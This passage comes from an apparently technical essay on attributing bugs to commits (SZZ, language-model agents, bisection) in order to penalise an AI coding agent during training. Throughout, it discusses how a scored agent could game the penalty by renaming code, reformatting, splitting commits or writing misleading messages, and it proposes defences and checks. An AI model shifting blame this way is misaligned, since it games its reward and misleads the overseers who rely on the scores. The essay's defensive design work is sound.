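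Kondo and colleagues also tested Claude Code after removing every commit message in the repository, including the fix's own. Its F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.751, but the difference was not statistically significant. It ran more commands to make up for the missing text, and the cost rose from 16.6 to 19.8 cents per fix. With only 79 fixes, the test could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

This is the most useful of these results for designing a penalty, because a scoring tool can remove commit messages before the attributing agent sees them, which prevents them from misleading it. Removing them would also discard useful information, such as the hash in a revert message or a bug number that links two attempts at a repair, but an ordinary program could follow those links first. Names and comments in the code would remain, and the scored agent writes some of them, so they could still mislead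 the attributing agent.

### Why accuracy on honest histories isn't enough

The developers who wrote the commits in these test histories weren't trying to influence an attribution tool. An F1 score is an average over the bugs such developers happen to produce, and an agent that benefits from attribution errors can change which kinds of bugs the tool is used on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool identifies the right commit for 95% of ordinary bugs but only 40% of bugs where a rename has since changed the faulty line. If one bug in ten involves such a rename, the tool is right 89.5% of the time. If the agent's habits raise that share to six in ten, the same tool is right only 62% of the time.

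The tests with missing messages don't settle whether a misleading message would fool an agent. An agent with no message has to look elsewhere, whereas a plausible but wrong message gives it a reason to stop. Agents already often stop too early when nobody has tampered with the history. In 24 of the 50 errors sampled for AgentSZZ, the agent had settled on a plausible commit nearby and hadn't traced the bug back to its origin. Risse and Böhme accept that their agents may be using superficial cues, such as matching the removed lines, without understanding the bug.

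No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a history written by someone with a stake in the result, or on one with misleading commit messages. The methods could be harder to mislead than blame, because an agent that opens Ben's commit E can see that it only renames a variable, which blame cannot detect. They could also be easier to mislead, because they take in more kinds of text.

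Their mistakes are also harder to trace. Anyone can rerun a blame command and see why it returned E. Claude Code gave the same answer in all three runs for 68 of the 79 fixes, but for 62 of those 68, the runs took different steps to reach it.

### Running a failing test on old versions

*Bisection* looks for the cause by running the program. It needs a test that fails because of the bug, an old version that passes it and a later version that doesn't. It runs the test on the version halfway between them, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats until it reaches the first version that fails. A history of 1,000 commits takes about ten runs.

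For the pricing bug, the test could require that an item priced at 100 with a 20% discount costs at least 80. The test can't require exactly 80 because Ana's version A had no discounts yet and correctly charged 100. A passes, B fails because it charges −1900, and every later version fails until the fix, so bisection returns B.

Ben's rename makes no difference, because the function returns −1900 before and after it. Reformatting has no effect either, as long as the program behaves the same. A test that calls a function by name can still break if somebody renames the function, so testing what the customer sees at the checkout is safer.

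Bisection also ignores the fix, so its result is the same whether the fix contains unrelated edits, only adds lines or changes a different file from the commit that introduced the bug. An agent therefore can't shift blame by changing the wording or layout of a fix, provided that somebody else supplies the test.

The method has three requirements, and real projects often fail to meet them.

Bisection needs a reliable test, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the commits. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) defines flaky tests as ones that can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. If a test gives the wrong result one time in 20, at random, a search that runs it ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one error. Running the test three times at each step and taking the majority result cuts that to about 7%, but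 requires up to three times as many runs.

Bisection needs versions that run, and old code may depend on libraries that no longer exist. The LLMBisect paper says that an input known to trigger a bug often doesn't work on other versions because of small differences between them. AgentSZZ leaves bisection out of its tools because it involves compiling and running the code. Git can skip a version that won't run, but the search may then end with several suspect commits instead of one. If they all belong to the same task, the penalty can still go to that task.

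**Bisection assumes a single change from good to bad.** *Time Travel* (2025), which combines bisection with a language model, formally states the assumption that every version before the guilty commit passes and every version from that commit onwards fails. It adds that this rarely holds in practice. For example, if Ben reverts B and later restores it, the bug disappears and comes back, and bisection may return either B or the commit that restored it.

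Some methods save time by choosing which versions to test. *BISCEPTER* (2026) picks the next version based on how far back past bugs began. *Fonte* (2022) ranks commits by their connection to the code that a failing test ran, which reduced the number of bisection steps in 98% of cases. If the ranking only sets the order of the search, a bad ranking makes the search slower but not less accurate. Discarding commits is riskier. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change* (2025) reports that dropping every commit unrelated to the code the failing tests ran left an average of 12.4% of the commits across 703 bugs. Such a filter could drop the commit that introduced the bug if that commit changed only a settings file.

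Even a perfect search doesn't settle which commit to blame when one commit introduces a fault and another triggers it. In the earlier example where commit D switched on a summer sale, the choice of test determined whether B or D was blamed. The two language-model methods also differ on this. LLMBisect attributes the bug to the last commit that made it possible to trigger, while AgentSZZ attributes it only to the commit that introduced the faulty logic.

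The designer of a penalty has to choose a rule for assigning blame before seeing whose commit is at stake. One reasonable rule is to blame a commit if its code was already wrong when written, given the inputs the rest of the program used or was meant to use at the time. In the summer-sale story, this rule blames B, because discounts elsewhere in the shop were already whole percentages. If Ana's formula was right until the agent changed the checkout form, the rule blames the agent's change. Applying the rule requires establishing what the program was meant to do at the time, which takes work and can be disputed.

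Language models can also be combined with the test used in bisection. A model proposes a commit, and a program runs the test on that commit and on its parent. If the parent passes and the commit fails, the failure began with that commit, however the model found it. If Ben's rename had misled the model into choosing E, the test would fail both before and after E, and the program would reject the answer. This takes two test runs instead of ten. Kondo and colleagues did much the same by hand for four disputed bugs, and the AgentSZZ paper suggests running the code as future work. Nobody seems to have measured how well this check works as a routine step in scoring.

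### Rules for the reward itself

A designer can combine any of these methods with a more carefully designed reward. No published training run has tested any of the measures in this table with SZZ supplying the penalty.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide commit messages from the attribution tool | Tested, on honest histories only | About 3 cents per fix |
| Bisect with a failing test | Established way to find causes | A reliable test and versions that run |
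| Treat an untraceable bug as unknown | Proposal; Cursor made a similar repair to its reward | A second search, and sometimes a person |
| Score the task or pull request | Proposal; follows from the arithmetic of the rule | Vaguer feedback |
| Have someone else write or label the fix | Proposal | A second programmer or model |
| Check a random sample by hand | Hand checks have found wrong labels | Expert time |
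| Check that harmless edits don't move the blame | Proposal; a similar check exists for another task | About $2 per bug with Claude Code |

A reward rule is harder to mislead if it treats the result as unknown instead of clean when a bug can't be traced. The shop's rule gives the same reward for an untraceable bug as for no bug. In the 2,102 fixes studied for AgenticSZZ, 14.1% of the bug-inducing commits belonged to fixes with no lines to blame.

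The rule could instead keep the bug open and pass it to a method that doesn't need deleted lines. AgentSZZ found 64% of the bug-introducing commits for fixes like these, at about a cent each. If that also fails, the designer can leave individual scores unchanged and count the unresolved bugs. A rise in that count after the penalty starts would be a warning sign that isn't visible in the scores. Charging everyone who had touched the file would leave none of these bugs unassigned, but it would also punish people for working on old code.

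This measure doesn't help when SZZ returns the wrong commit rather than none. In the same study, a further 28% of bug-introducing commits were elsewhere in the history, before or after the commits that blame returned.

PR-SZZ and WIA-SZZ group commits when they search for the one that introduced a defect. Grouping commits for the score as well removes the agent's reward for splitting up its work. Grouping them by pull request is convenient, but the agent may decide how many pull requests to open. Grouping them by task is harder to exploit if somebody else assigns the tasks.

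Blaming larger units, such as whole tasks, also makes some errors harmless. Simple-SZZ-Agent gave 13 wrong answers on the 100 recent kernel fixes. In one, it named the commit next to the right one in the same patch series. If both commits belonged to one task, the task's penalty would be the same. The drawback is less precise feedback about which commit caused the defect.

If someone else writes the fix, the scored agent can't choose which lines the fix replaces. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents write most of the early fixes to their own code, so banning them from doing so would move a lot of work to others.

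It would take less work to let the agent repair its own bug and have another person or model mark the lines that matter before anyone runs blame. The labeller should gain nothing from the result, so another copy of the scored model would be a poor choice if the two share a score. Labels will still contain some mistakes. Labelling also doesn't help with renaming or reformatting done after the bug is introduced and before the fix is written. If the labeller writes a failing test instead, bisection can deal with both problems.

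Random hand checks are a weak deterrent. Suppose a person reviews one fixed bug in 20 and always restores the right blame. An agent that shifts a full 2-point penalty still escapes it in 19 cases out of 20, so its average gain falls only from 2 points to 1.9. To cancel that gain, the reviewer would have to add a 38-point penalty to each case they caught. They would also have to distinguish blame shifting from ordinary tidying, although the two usually look the same in the history.

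Hand checks are much better for measuring how often the attribution is wrong. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen bugs gives the share of correct verdicts to within about 7 percentage points. If that share falls for the agent's bugs during training but stays the same for everyone else's, that is good evidence that something has changed. The sample must be random, because checking only the cases where two methods disagree would miss the ones where both make the same mistake. The reviewers must also know the project, since even careful outsiders couldn't judge some of the kernel's labels.

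### Checking whether harmless edits move the blame

The right answer to "who caused this bug?" shouldn't change because somebody reformats a file. A designer can test for this directly, using a copy of the repository so that the real history stays as it is:

1. Choose a bug that somebody has fixed, and run the attribution method on the original history.
2. In the copy, add a commit by an invented author just before the fix. It reformats the faulty function or renames a variable in it. Then reapply the fix on top.
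3. In another copy, split the commit that the method blamed into two or three smaller ones, or join commits from the same task.
4. Run the project's tests to check that the program still behaves as it did.
5. Run the attribution method on each copy and see whether it still blames the same work.

If the method blamed B and B is then split, blaming a piece of B counts as blaming the same work. In the pricing example, B-SZZ fails if the copy contains a rename like Ben's, because the blame moves to the invented author. Bisection with the checkout test still returns B.

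Language-model agents can give different answers on the same history. Claude Code did so across three runs on 11 of the 79 fixes, about 14%. The test should therefore measure how much more often the answer changes between the original history and an edited copy than between two runs on the original. Three runs on the original and three on each of three edited copies make 12 runs, which cost about $2 per bug at Claude Code's price. B-SZZ needs only computer time.

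Nobody appears to have tried this proposed check on SZZ. The closest precedent comes from *AgentXploit* (2026), a system that searches the code of AI agents for security holes. Its developers renamed functions and variables, removed comments and moved files in 20 test cases, and confirmed that each program still worked. The success rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, but that drop understates how often the outcome changed, since four of the 60 paired runs got worse and two got better.

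Higo and colleagues' SZZBench would be a good place to start, because it generates commit histories in which the bug-introducing commit is known. For 84 of its scenarios, tests already run the code at every commit, so it is easy to confirm that an added edit is harmless. Their published results don't include any language-model agents.

Testing a method requires cases with known answers, because a method can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rule that always blamed the author of the oldest commit would pass every consistency check. Consistency checks also cover only the edits their designers included, and an agent in training might find others.

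The same procedure could protect individual authors once a penalty is in use. If a harmless edit changes which commit is blamed for a bug, the result depends on how people arranged the history, and the penalty can be withheld until a test or a person determines which commit introduced the bug. With B-SZZ, nearly every penalty would have to be withheld until such a check was done.
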